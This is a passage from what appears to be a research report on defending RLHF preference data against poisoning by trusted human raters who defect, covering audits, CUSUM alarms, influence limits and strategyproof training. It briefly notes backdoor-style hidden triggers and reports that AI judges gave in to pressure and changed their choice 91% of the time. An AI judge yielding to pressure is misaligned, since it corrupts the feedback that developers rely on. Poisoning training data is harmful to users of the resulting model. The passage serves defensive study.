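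In a simulation, a program moving around a small grid chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack with this defence, the same as the ordinary method without an attack. But the settings strongly favoured the defender. The paper's formulas and parameter values imply about 8 trillion judgments per item, with fewer than one in five million of them false. The researchers point out that no algorithm can work if the attacker can change an unlimited number of answers. A rating platform can limit this by checking identities and allowing one vote per person, so that five saboteurs can cast at most five false votes on an item. But meeting the proof's conditions would still take far more honest votes than any developer could buy.

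### Redundancy, testing and AI feedback

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators and taking a majority vote on each comparison. This protects clear comparisons well, but it is less effective on close ones, where honest raters often disagree. Suppose five of 1,000 equal raters are saboteurs, and the platform goes from one judgment per item to three. If honest raters are right 95% of the time, the share of labels that the saboteurs turn from right to wrong falls from 0.48% to 0.14%. If honest raters are right only 70% of the time, that share rises from 0.35% to 0.44%, because each saboteur votes on three times as many items and one false vote decides the result whenever the honest raters split. In both cases, the extra votes still make the labels more accurate overall.

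Testing before release should catch general damage, and probably also an obvious change such as longer answers. It will catch a shift on one subject only if the tests cover that subject in enough detail. A hidden trigger is even harder to catch, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. Further training after the poisoned stage might weaken any of these effects, but these experiments mostly measured the model right after that stage.

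Developers can also dilute false labels by getting some of their feedback from AI judges or automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works. If 90% of the feedback came from these sources, the five saboteurs' share would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%. Sensitive or specialised subjects, where protection matters most, would get less of it if the developer kept human raters for them. AI judges can also be influenced. When Wu explicitly pressured 13 of them to change their choice, the median judge changed its choice 91% of the time. If a developer trained the AI judge on human comparisons that included false ones, the judge could apply the saboteurs' preference to far more items than they rated.

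## Catching a trusted rater who has changed

Filters that ignore who made each comparison miss many false labels, so a developer also has to watch the raters. The simplest way is a random audit, in which someone the developer trusts rejudges a sample of each rater's finished work. The auditor picks the items after the rater has answered, so the rater can't recognise them in advance, as some raters learn to do with gold questions.

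If the developer audits a share *q* of the items and a rater gives *d* false labels, the chance of auditing at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^d$$

A 5% audit has an 87% chance of catching at least one of 40 false labels, and on average it first catches one at the 20th false label. A 1% audit lowers the chance to 33% and delays the first catch to the 100th false label on average. A 10% audit raises the chance to 98.5% but requires twice as many checks as a 5% audit.

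This arithmetic assumes the auditor can be certain a label is false, which is realistic for some work. In *MKA* (2026), people judged whether AI agents' work met specific pass-or-fail criteria, mostly about facts, figures and structure. Any two raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. With agreement that high, even two failed audits in a short period would be hard to explain as honest disagreement.

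### Why preferences need many more checks

Honest raters disagree much more often about which of two answers is better. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI models' work with that of human professionals, experts in the relevant occupations agreed on 71% of comparisons. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples, compared with a usual range of 60% to 75%. An honest rater will therefore fail about one audit in four, so a single disagreement doesn't show that a rater has changed.

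The developer has to look for a change in the rate of agreement instead. Suppose a rater who used to agree with the auditor 73% of the time now agrees only 63% of the time. The average evidence from each check is

$$0.63\ln\frac{0.63}{0.73}+0.37\ln\frac{0.37}{0.27}\approx 0.0238$$

The results are 100 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one once the log-likelihood ratios from the checks add up to ln 100, or 4.61. That takes about 194 checks, or about 3,900 labels at a 5% audit rate. A saboteur would have to lie on about 22% of items to cause this drop, so they would submit about 850 false labels before the checks reached that threshold.

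A rater who lied on every item would agree with the auditor only 27% of the time and stand out after about ten checks, or 200 labels. Halving the share of lies roughly quadruples the number of checks needed, so about twice as many false labels get through before the rater is caught.

Checking expert work is especially slow. Each comparison in *GDPval* took over an hour on average, so 194 of them would take an expert nearly five working weeks.

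Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied the related problem of how to distinguish raters who judge every item carefully from those who sometimes guess. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal inspector who knew what share of people would prefer each answer had to inspect 100 to 500 items per rater to reach a reliable verdict. The fourth dataset required far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. The researchers consider expert inspection on this scale infeasible, because a company that could afford it could pay the experts to do the labelling.

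One recommended alternative to expert checks is to give raters some items twice, which needs no expert and often takes fewer checks. The first answer should date from before the rater defected, because a saboteur could otherwise repeat the same lie. Exam boards similarly check whether markers have become stricter or more lenient. Donoghue and Sgammato's *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* describes having old exam answers marked again later.

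If honest raters repeated their own earlier choices 90% of the time, about 38 repeated items would give evidence as strong as 194 audits. A saboteur who recognised an old item could still repeat the honest answer. The test also needs items on which people have settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions months apart were only weakly related.

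### Adding up the evidence

A developer who checks raters continuously doesn't know when a change might begin. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control and is designed for this problem. For a rater who normally agrees with the auditor 73% of the time, it could work as follows:

1. Start the rater's sum at zero.
2. After each audited item, subtract 1 if the rater and the auditor agree, and add 2 if they disagree.
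3. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the sum reaches a chosen level, such as 20.

The scores of −1 and +2 are the logarithms in the formula above, −0.15 and +0.32, scaled up and rounded. At 73% agreement the sum falls by 0.19 per check on average, so it stays near zero. At 63% it rises by 0.11 on average. The third step keeps the sum from going below zero, so a patient saboteur can't use 10,000 honest answers to offset later lies.

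Setting the alarm level means balancing false alarms against delay. The table assumes 1,000 raters each judge 500 comparisons a week and the developer audits 5% of those comparisons.

| Alarm level | False alarms per week if all 1,000 are honest | Average time to catch a rater who lies on 22% of items | False labels by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 3 weeks | 330 |
| 20 | 17 | 5 weeks | 500 |
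| 30 | 2 | 8 weeks | 870 |

With the alarm set at level 20, a rater who began lying on every item would trigger it in less than a week. A rater who lied on only 5% of items would take about half a year, so the method is poor at catching someone who lies infrequently. An honest rater would trigger the alarm by chance about once every 14 months.

### How much real raters change

Change detection works best if honest raters are stable. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examined nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk workers who described images, wrote questions about them or checked other people's answers. Among workers who did at least 100 tasks, accuracy changed by only about three percentage points on average between the start and end of their work. A worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last 10% of tasks with an average error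 of 3.4%.

The researchers conclude that once employers have identified good workers, they can cut back on gold questions. This makes sense if the workers are honest, but it is also the policy a patient saboteur would hope for. A rule of thumb cited in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) has a similar problem. It sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels, so a rater would get 100 gold questions in the first 10,000 labels but only 41 in the next 10,000.

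Raters' accuracy is less stable when the work varies. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) covers about six months of work on a Chinese platform, with six million annotations from 2,413 workers. Some workers' accuracy on a particular set of tasks differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. A developer who moved raters to a new kind of task without adjusting the expected agreement rate could set off many false alarms.

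Quality can also fall within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked at people who each labelled 200 images and found 18 whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves. The researchers chose three people with distinct patterns of decline for closer study, and two of the three had passed the attention checks.

Several studies have tried to use such changes to improve quality control. *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014) modelled 63 workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. The model uses the order of a worker's past right and wrong answers to predict whether the next answer will be right, so it can distinguish someone who is improving from someone who is getting worse. After the least certain predictions were left out, the resulting labels were 79% accurate, compared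 with 71% when the researchers used each worker's running average instead and 59% for the workers' original labels. Some of the gain over the original labels presumably comes from leaving out uncertain cases.

Feldman and Bernstein (2014), in *Behavior-Based Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing Markets*, came closer to the factory approach by testing whether 15 measures of crowd workers' behaviour could reveal a drop in quality as it happened. They describe their preliminary results as promising.

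*Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) considers workers who fake good work until they think the testing has stopped. Its program decides when to test a worker, assign real work or dismiss the worker. In simulations where workers could lapse into guessing, the program learned to test heavily at the start, then make about one question in six a gold question, with more after a wrong answer. If workers never lapsed, testing only at the start was best. The value of repeated tests therefore depends on how likely a developer thinks a good rater is to change.

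On one set of answers from real workers, the program's labels were 90.8% accurate, compared with 87.5% for a single test at the start and 79.8% for no testing. But the records didn't include the order of the answers, so the researchers shuffled them and could not test whether the program would catch a real change. The method also needs questions with objective answers. These studies show that tracking raters over time can help with ordinary declines in quality, but none tested a real rater who had deliberately defected.

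### Where to check, and when to train

Auditing trusted raters less often saves little money. At three minutes per check and $15 an hour, reducing the audit rate from 5% to 1% for 100 trusted raters would save $1,500 a week, but catching the rater in the table at level 20 would take 23 weeks instead of five. Since trusted raters have the most influence, it makes sense to audit them at least as often as newcomers. Auditing both groups equally would still miss someone who lies on only a few items.

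Auditing high-stakes items more often helps with that. Suppose 50 of a rater's 1,000 comparisons are high-stakes, and the rater lies on ten of those. Auditing 5% of all comparisons has a 40% chance of including at least one lie. Auditing half of the high-stakes items and about 2.6% of the rest raises that chance to 99.9% with the same number of checks. The auditor must still decide whether a disagreement is a lie, and the developer has to know in advance which subjects matter. A saboteur with an unexpected goal, such as favouring one company's products, might face fewer audits than before.

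Neither policy prevents harm if the developer trains on the labels before the alarm sounds. Holding each batch for five weeks would let the developer discard most of the false labels in a typical case at level 20. But the small data contracts that Lambert describes last only about six weeks, so this delay would almost double the time before the developer could use all the data. Holding labels for one week would be a shorter delay and would still be long enough to catch a rater who lied on every item.

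A developer who holds labels back can also audit more of them without waiting for the rater to produce new ones. This is especially useful at the end of a project, when raters have the least to lose. Auditing 194 of a rater's last 500 comparisons would cost about $146, or $14,600 for 100 trusted raters. An audit of that size would be enough to find a rater who lied on 22% of the final batch, but not one who lied on 5%.

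### Removing old labels

After discovering a saboteur, a developer has to decide how much of that person's earlier work to remove. Discarding everything, as Appen does by default, is the safest choice but wastes the honest labels. With CUSUM, the developer can instead discard only the labels given since the sum last stood at zero, which is a reasonable estimate of when the change began. The estimate can be wrong, and it won't reveal a few earlier lies, so someone should still reread the older work on sensitive subjects.

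A developer can remove the rater's labels only if it has recorded who gave each one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that the preference datasets available to researchers don't reliably include rater IDs. A developer who buys finished labels might have to ask the platform who gave them. Deleting the labels after training doesn't undo their effect on the model, so the developer may have to retrain it. To judge whether retraining is worthwhile, the developer can train the reward model with and without the rater's labels and compare the results. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* uses a similar technique, deletion analysis, to identify spammers.

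With a sensitive alarm, automatically deleting flagged raters' labels would waste a lot of honest work. At level 20, if the 17 honest raters flagged each week had given 10,000 labels each, deleting all their work would remove 170,000 labels a week, while the whole workforce produced 500,000. Setting the labels aside until someone has checked more of them would waste much less.

### Looking for raters who err together

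Comparing raters' errors can expose both accounts that run the same software and people who coordinate their lies. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes extensions of the Dawid-Skene model that group raters, so the model no longer has to treat all their errors as independent.

However, shared errors often have an innocent cause, such as similar tastes or use of the same chatbot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also raises the possibility that stressful working conditions push many people's judgments in the same direction. Before suspecting a plot, a developer should check whether the flagged raters worked the same shift, received the same instructions or saw the same distressing material.

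Such comparisons are also short of data. If a platform has 1,000 raters and randomly assigns three to each item, someone who judges 10,000 items will share only about 20 with any particular colleague. The developer could give everyone a common set of items, but would have to pay for many extra judgments, and raters might learn to recognise the set. Comparing every rater with every other means testing 499,500 pairs. Even if only one innocent pair in 10,000 looked suspicious by chance, the developer would have about 50 to investigate. The comparisons also can't catch a saboteur who works alone.

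### What false alarms cost honest raters

Most alarms will flag honest raters, even during an attack. Suppose five of the 1,000 raters start lying on 22% of their items at the same time. The alarm at level 20 takes nearly five weeks to catch a typical saboteur, and by then it will also have flagged about 77 honest raters. The odds that a flagged rater is a saboteur are then about 1 to 15. Further checks that favour sabotage by 100 to 1 would raise those odds to about 6.5 to 1, which still leaves a real chance of punishing an innocent person. A rater whose agreement has really fallen may also be ill, confused by new instructions or sincerely at odds with the auditor. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate a rater but weak grounds for dismissal.

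Losing work is a serious penalty for many raters. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, 86% of data workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. At the median wage and hours, a week's suspension without pay would cost a worker $435. Mistaken dismissals hurt developers too. Bragg and colleagues warn that such dismissals can lead workers to give an employer bad ratings, and Hata and colleagues argue that good workers are more likely to stay if employers tolerate their occasional errors.

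A platform can avoid most of this harm by letting flagged raters keep working on full pay while it holds back their labels. In the example, 17 flagged raters would earn $6,375 a week, less than 2% of the platform's $375,000 pay bill. Another 194 checks on each of them would cost about $2,500. If the platform later rejects the raters' work, it should still pay them. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), a toolkit for running crowdsourcing tasks, recommends this when an employer discards all of a worker's data.

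People who lose their jobs also need to know why. Platforms have some reason for secrecy. For example, OpenAI's contractors must not reveal certain clues when they review colleagues. But random audits make openness easier, because the developer doesn't need to reuse the items. A platform could show a rater the disputed comparisons, let them explain their choices and have a second auditor judge the items without seeing the rater's or the first auditor's answers. This would take time, and a capable saboteur could invent plausible reasons, but it would give honest raters a chance to correct a mistake.

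Constant monitoring has drawbacks even for raters who are never flagged. If their future work depends on agreeing with an auditor, they have a reason to guess the auditor's answer instead of giving their own opinion. Tracking behaviour or capturing screens also means watching people while they work, whereas auditing finished answers requires no new personal data. A developer can reduce the pressure to conform by auditing questions with clear answers where possible and not counting disagreements on questions of taste, but a saboteur could then lie more safely on those questions.

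## Limits on harm that hold whatever the rater does

Audits and alarms depend on catching a rater in the act. Another approach caps the harm that any rater can do, without trying to identify saboteurs or predict when they will defect. Even a saboteur who is never caught then achieves little. Computer scientists have proved several guarantees of this kind, mostly for websites that recommend films or merchants. The guarantees are strong, but preference comparisons only partly meet their assumptions.

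### An allowance for harm

Recommender systems predict what someone will like from other people's ratings, so businesses have a reason to buy ratings or create accounts that praise their products. Resnick and Sami summarise a defence against this, the influence limiter, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. It treats each rating as a change to a prediction. Once the true answer is known, the system can tell whether the change made the prediction better or worse.

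The limiter then caps the harm a rater could do on the next item at the net help that rater has given on earlier items, plus a small allowance of *c*/*n*. Here *n* is the number of fake accounts the system has to withstand, and *c* is the total harm it allows from all of them.

Suppose a system predicts the chance that the first of two responses is better. It measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, so a completely wrong prediction has an error of 1 and a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.25. One way to enforce the rule is as follows:

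1. Give each new account a credit of *c*/*n*.
2. When a rater answers, work out how far the answer would move the prediction at full influence. Move it only a fraction of that distance equal to the rater's credit, up to the full distance.
3. When the true answer arrives, work out how much the full move would have reduced or increased the error. Multiply this by the same fraction, and add the result to the rater's credit or subtract it.

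With *c* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, each account starts with a credit of 0.01. Suppose the prediction is 50%, and a new rater's answer would move it to 73% at full influence. The system moves it 1% of the way, to 50.23%. If the rater was right, the full move would have cut the error from 0.25 to 0.073, so the rater's credit rises by 0.0018. If the rater was wrong, the full move would have raised the error to 0.533, so the credit falls by 0.0028.

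Credit can never fall below zero, because one answer can't increase the error by more than 1. An account can therefore do at most 0.01 more harm than good over its lifetime. For 1,000 accounts the limit is 10, which is the extra error from turning ten perfect predictions into completely wrong ones. The guarantee requires some mild technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many raters are honest. Anyone who wants influence also has a reason to answer honestly, because accounts earn credit only when their answers help.

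### What honest raters lose

The system can't distinguish a new honest rater from a new saboteur, so at first it ignores most of what both contribute. The table shows how many checked answers a typical rater needs to reach full influence under the three steps above, assuming that the rater's accuracy is known to the system and that each prediction is 50% before the rater answers.

| Rater's accuracy | Protection against 1,000 accounts | Protection against 100,000 accounts |
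|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 answers | 60 answers |
| 0.73 | 160 answers | 310 answers |
| 0.60 | 900 answers | 1,800 answers |

Credit grows by a roughly constant percentage with each answer, so protecting against a hundred times as many accounts only doubles the wait. Resnick and Sami prove more generally that the information the limiter discards from each honest rater is at most of order log(*n*/*c*). This one-off loss is small for a rater who stays for years, but one who leaves after 100 answers may never have had much influence.

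Resnick and Sami also prove that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(*n*/*c*) from every genuine rater, so a better method could not avoid the loss. In their proof, the attackers answer at random. It takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from one who is guessing, and until then a system that restricts the guesser must also restrict the informed rater.

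No useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore everyone to do so. An influence limit therefore needs identity checks, or something else that makes accounts scarce, to keep the number of fake accounts in a Sybil attack within what it was built to handle.

### What a patient saboteur could still do

Under the limiter, a patient saboteur's false answers can worsen the predictions by at most the amount their earlier honest answers improved them, plus 0.01. This limit holds whether they defect after a week or after three years, and whether or not anyone notices.

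Credit is also harder to build than a good trust score. A rater earns almost no credit for agreeing with a prediction that is already right. If the prediction is at 95% and the rater's answer moves it to 98%, the error falls by only 0.002, compared with 0.177 in the earlier example. A saboteur therefore can't save up credit by answering easy items that others have already settled, although those answers would raise an ordinary trust score. For the same reason, a second account that copies the first earns little.

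However, a rater can build up a lot of credit. Once a rater with an accuracy of 0.73 has full influence, each checked answer adds about 0.053 on average, so another 1,000 would add about 53. That would offset about 187 wrong answers like the one in the example. A threshold of 0.9 on a beta reputation score would allow only about 111 wrong answers after 1,000 right ones. The limiter guarantees that the saboteur does no more harm than good on the limiter's own scale, but that can still allow many false answers.

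That scale is the main weakness. The limiter counts an error of 0.28 the same whether the question is about soup or nerve gas, so a saboteur can earn credit on many trivial items and use it on one that matters. This is the familiar trick of cheating only on valuable transactions. A developer can weight errors by importance. If an error on a weapons question counted 1,000 times as much, a rater with a credit of 53 could move that prediction only about 5% of the way. But the developer would have to know beforehand which items are important, and honest experts would have little influence on those items.

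The limiter also measures only the immediate change in a prediction. A false rating may mislead the system about later items, and the rater isn't penalized for that. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious problem in recommender systems than in prediction markets, where it is difficult for traders to mislead each other this way. Recommender systems often use well-known formulas, so an attacker can work out in advance how a rating will affect later predictions. In RLHF, most of a rating's effect is indirect, because the reward model scores answers that no rater has seen.

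### Doing nearly as well as the best rater

An older guarantee compares the platform's results with those of its best rater. The weighted majority algorithm gives every rater a weight of 1, follows the side with more weight on each item, and halves the weight of everyone who turns out to be wrong. If there are *n* raters and the best of them makes *m* mistakes, the platform makes at most

$$2.41\,(m+\log_2 n)$$

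mistakes. The proof is short. Whenever the platform is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. The total starts at *n* and can never fall below the best rater's own weight, which is one half multiplied by itself *m* times. This limits how often the platform can be wrong.

If the best of 1,000 raters makes 50 mistakes, the platform makes at most 144, however many items there are. This holds even if the other 999 are all hostile, work together and change their behaviour whenever they like. Unlike the log-odds rule, the algorithm doesn't need raters to have a fixed accuracy or to make mistakes independently.

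Suppose a saboteur answers the first 1,000 items perfectly, while the best honest rater gets 30 of them wrong. The saboteur then has about a billion times as much weight as the honest rater, and can decide roughly 30 items alone before the honest rater catches up. A platform that had followed the best honest rater from the start would also have made 30 mistakes. The saboteur's lead limits how many items they can decide alone, but they can still choose which ones, so the problem of unequal stakes remains.

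The bound is much less useful when even the best rater often disagrees with the verdict that counts as true. If that rater is wrong on 27% of 10,000 items, the formula allows the platform about 6,500 mistakes, and tossing a coin would produce only 5,000. A randomised version does better. It follows one rater on each item, chosen with a probability proportional to that rater's weight. With a well-chosen penalty for mistakes, it makes at most about

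$$m+2\sqrt{m\ln n}$$

mistakes on average, or 2,973 in this example. The gap between the platform's mistakes and the best rater's is called regret. Here it is at most 273, or under 3% of the items.

Both versions require every rater to judge every item, which would mean 10 million judgments in this example. Variants that let each rater judge only some items guarantee that the platform does nearly as well as each rater on the items that rater judged, which gives no protection on an item that only saboteurs judged.

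### When most users are hostile

Christiano points out in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (2016) that most systems that pool people's data are vulnerable to even a small number of dishonest users. His earlier paper, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014), gives a method that still works when most users are dishonest. In each round, the system proposes an interaction between two users, or between a user and something like a film or a merchant. If the interaction goes ahead, the users learn how good or bad it was for them and report it.

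The benchmark is what a group of honest users would have earned if they had known each other from the start and dealt only with each other. With *N* users, *T* rounds and payoffs between −*ρ* and *ρ*, the group's total falls short of this by at most the order of

$$\rho\sqrt[3]{NT^2}$$

To achieve this, a central program keeps a table of the probability that each pair should interact. It starts by letting everyone interact. After each report, a learning algorithm lowers the probability for some pairs and raises it for others. If outsiders were taking a lot from an honest group, the group would do better if its members dealt only with each other. The algorithm is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed change of this sort, so such large losses can't continue.

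The bound holds for every possible group of users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share a system, and each does nearly as well as it would alone. This handles honest disagreement better than any method that assumes one true verdict.

In return, users need a long history. If payoffs run from −1 to 1 and each user takes part in 1,000 interactions, each additional dishonest user can reduce the others' combined payoff by about 100, ignoring constant factors. Christiano proves that no method can limit this loss to less than about 32, because honest users need that much experience to recognise someone as dishonest. The published version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), describes the number of interactions each user needs as constant, meaning that it doesn't grow with the size of the community, though it may still be large. The 2014 version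 estimates tens of thousands for plausible settings and suggests that better bounds might reduce this to hundreds.

The method is also not designed for a workforce with only a few saboteurs. Its bound on loss is about 100 per user over 1,000 interactions, even if only five users in 1,000 are hostile. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) has a related result that suits that case better. In its setting, the system repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of strategies, and users report how well each one did. If a share *α* of the users are manipulative and each user makes *k* decisions, the extra loss per user is roughly √(*kα*). With five hostile users in 1,000 and 1,000 decisions each, that is about 2.2.

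A developer could use something similar to choose between several versions of a model. But the result assumes that users report on every version each time, including those the system didn't choose. When there are many options and users can report only on the chosen one, Christiano proves that pooling their reports safely is essentially impossible, and each user might as well experiment alone.

These methods need less overlap between users than the influence limiter does, but allow more harm per fake account. Christiano warns that the 2014 bounds are too loose to discourage someone from creating many accounts, and suggests a refundable deposit. The method also relies on honest users to report their payoffs truthfully, even though users could sometimes gain by understating them.

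### Adding a few trusted judgments

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider a problem closer to data collection. A manager wants to find the best share *β* of a large set of items, such as the best half of many written answers. A share *α* of the raters are reliable, and the rest may do anything, including working together with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each rater judges a random selection of items, and the manager judges a few.

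The method looks for large groups of raters who broadly agree with each other. Two raters have seldom judged the same items, so the method infers the groups from all the ratings together. If 40% of the raters are reliable, at most two separate groups can be that large. The manager's judgments then show which group to believe.

Without those judgments, the problem can't be solved when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Saboteurs could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly, but with the items shuffled, so that they praised the wrong items just as consistently. Nothing in the ratings would distinguish the two groups.

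Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the selected items are on average at most *ε* worse than the true best ones, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Each rater has to judge a number of items of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}$$

and the manager a number of the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Neither number depends on how many raters there are. The proof assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and rank items in roughly the same order as the manager, though they may be harsher or more lenient.

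Suppose the manager wants the best half of the items, with an average loss of at most 0.2. Leaving out constant factors, if 90% of raters are reliable, the manager judges about 120 items and each rater about 1,700. If only 40% are reliable, the manager judges about 160 and each rater nearly 20,000. The raters therefore do most of the judging. The researchers think the number for raters could probably be reduced, while the manager's number is close to the minimum in many cases.

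The manager should judge items only after the raters have finished, as in a random audit. The theorem allows unreliable raters to behave in any way, so it also covers a rater who works honestly and then defects.

However, the guarantee concerns average quality, and a saboteur with a narrow goal can succeed while barely lowering the average. Suppose the manager selects 50,000 items from a set of 100,000, and saboteurs get 500 worthless items about one company into the selection. If those items replaced perfect ones, average quality would fall by only 0.01. A guarantee with *ε* = 0.2 would allow a drop 20 times as large. Reducing *ε* to 0.01 would multiply each rater's work by 160,000.

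### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters want to steer a model towards their own preferences but not to damage it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study whether training can remove these raters' reason to lie. In their setup, each of *k* raters has a reward function, which is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights specific to that rater. The developer wants the model that maximises the raters' average satisfaction. A method is strategyproof if every rater does best by answering truthfully, whatever the others do.

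They show that two existing methods for learning from raters with different preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, one rater strongly disagrees with all the others and pretends to care a great deal about a feature that no rater actually cares about. The method treats this exaggeration as a real preference, so the resulting model doesn't reflect what the other raters wanted.

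Full protection can greatly reduce average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, where *k* is the number of raters. With 40 raters, that is 2.5%. The proof draws on a classic voting result, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always obey one particular rater or always choose between the same two options, and either can leave nearly everyone dissatisfied.

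One proposed method, which is only approximately strategyproof, estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five raters give brevity weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last rater pretends to have a weight of 5, the average rises from 0.4 to 1.28, but the median stays at 0.4. The method also allows for uncertainty in its estimates by choosing the model with the best worst-case result.

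A median is useful against patient saboteurs because a good record doesn't increase anyone's influence over it. Five saboteurs in a pool of 1,000 could move the median by at most five places in the ranking of raters, no matter how long they had waited. Strategyproofness alone would not provide this protection, because a rater who truly wanted a harmful model would have no reason to lie, and the method would count that preference like any other.

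The guarantee has demanding conditions. It assumes that the developer knows the relevant features and that some model can produce any combination of them within a given range. Each rater also has to judge enough varied examples for the method to estimate that rater's weights. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per rater, the loss is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$$

With ten features and 40 raters, reducing the second term to 0.1 would take 1.6 million comparisons from each rater, ignoring constants and how varied the examples are. The first term would still be 0.5. These are worst-case bounds, so the method may do much better in practice, but they offer little assurance for a real reward model, which uses far more than ten features.

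Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe a method by Hao and Duan that is closer to a trust score. It takes a weighted average of raters' answers and adjusts the weights over time to find the most accurate rater and reward truthful answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that the method assumes raters only want to influence the estimated rewards, when real raters would care about how the finished model behaves.

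### Applying the limits to preference data

The influence limiter and weighted majority voting both need the true answer to each item. For preference comparisons, the nearest substitute is a trusted auditor's verdict, and a developer can afford to audit only a sample of items. If the developer audits 5% of them, the limiter would have to count each audited answer 20 times to make up for the unaudited ones. The guarantee would then hold on average but not with certainty. To reach full influence, a new rater with an accuracy of 0.73 would need about 260 audited answers, which means producing 5,200 labels. At 500 labels a week, that takes more than ten weeks, longer than the six-week contracts that Lambert describes.

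Reputation lag causes more trouble. The limiter updates a rater's credit before the next item, but with weekly batches a saboteur could put the same credit at risk 500 times before the developer saw any results. To keep the strict guarantee, the developer would have to divide the rater's credit across the batch. By a rough calculation, the same honest rater would then need about four years to reach full influence. The possible loss under Christiano's method also grows with the number of simultaneous interactions. A developer using such a limit would need to score answers within hours or accept a looser guarantee.

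The developer must also choose whose verdict counts as true. The limiter measures how much a rater helps to predict one target's opinions, where the target may be a person or a group with shared tastes. If the developer's auditors are the target, sincere dissenters lose credit just as they would lose points under an agreement score. Christiano's guarantee protects every group, but only because each user makes separate decisions. A developer who trains one model for everybody has to choose between the groups or combine them, and no theorem about manipulation can determine how. Keeping separate credit for each of several panels would preserve more views but leave less data for each panel. Resnick and Sami list safely combining information from several targets as an open problem.

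A developer could capture a rater's indirect effects as well by training the reward model with and without that rater's labels, as it might after discovering a saboteur, and comparing the two versions on audited items. Doing this for 1,000 raters would take 1,000 extra training runs, so it is more realistic for a small number of highly trusted raters, whose influence is also the most dangerous.

A fixed cap is less elegant but much easier to use. Suppose no rater may supply more than 1% of the comparisons on any subject, and all comparisons count equally. Five saboteurs can then supply at most 5%. If honest raters prefer the better kind of answer 88% of the time, the saboteurs can reduce its lead in the Bradley-Terry model from 2 points to 1.63. If honest raters prefer it only 60% of the time, the lead falls from 0.41 to 0.28. The saboteurs can't reverse the preference in either case, and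 this holds regardless of their records, when they defect or whether the developer learns the true answers.

The cap requires at least 100 different people for every subject, and comparisons must be sorted into subjects that match what a saboteur might target. Random assignment roughly enforces the cap in a large pool, but a small pool of experts can't meet it. Resnick and Sami prefer limits that grow with a rater's record because a fixed limit ignores more of what good raters know. With preference comparisons, where a record is slow to build and hard to verify, losing that information may be less harmful than relying on the record.
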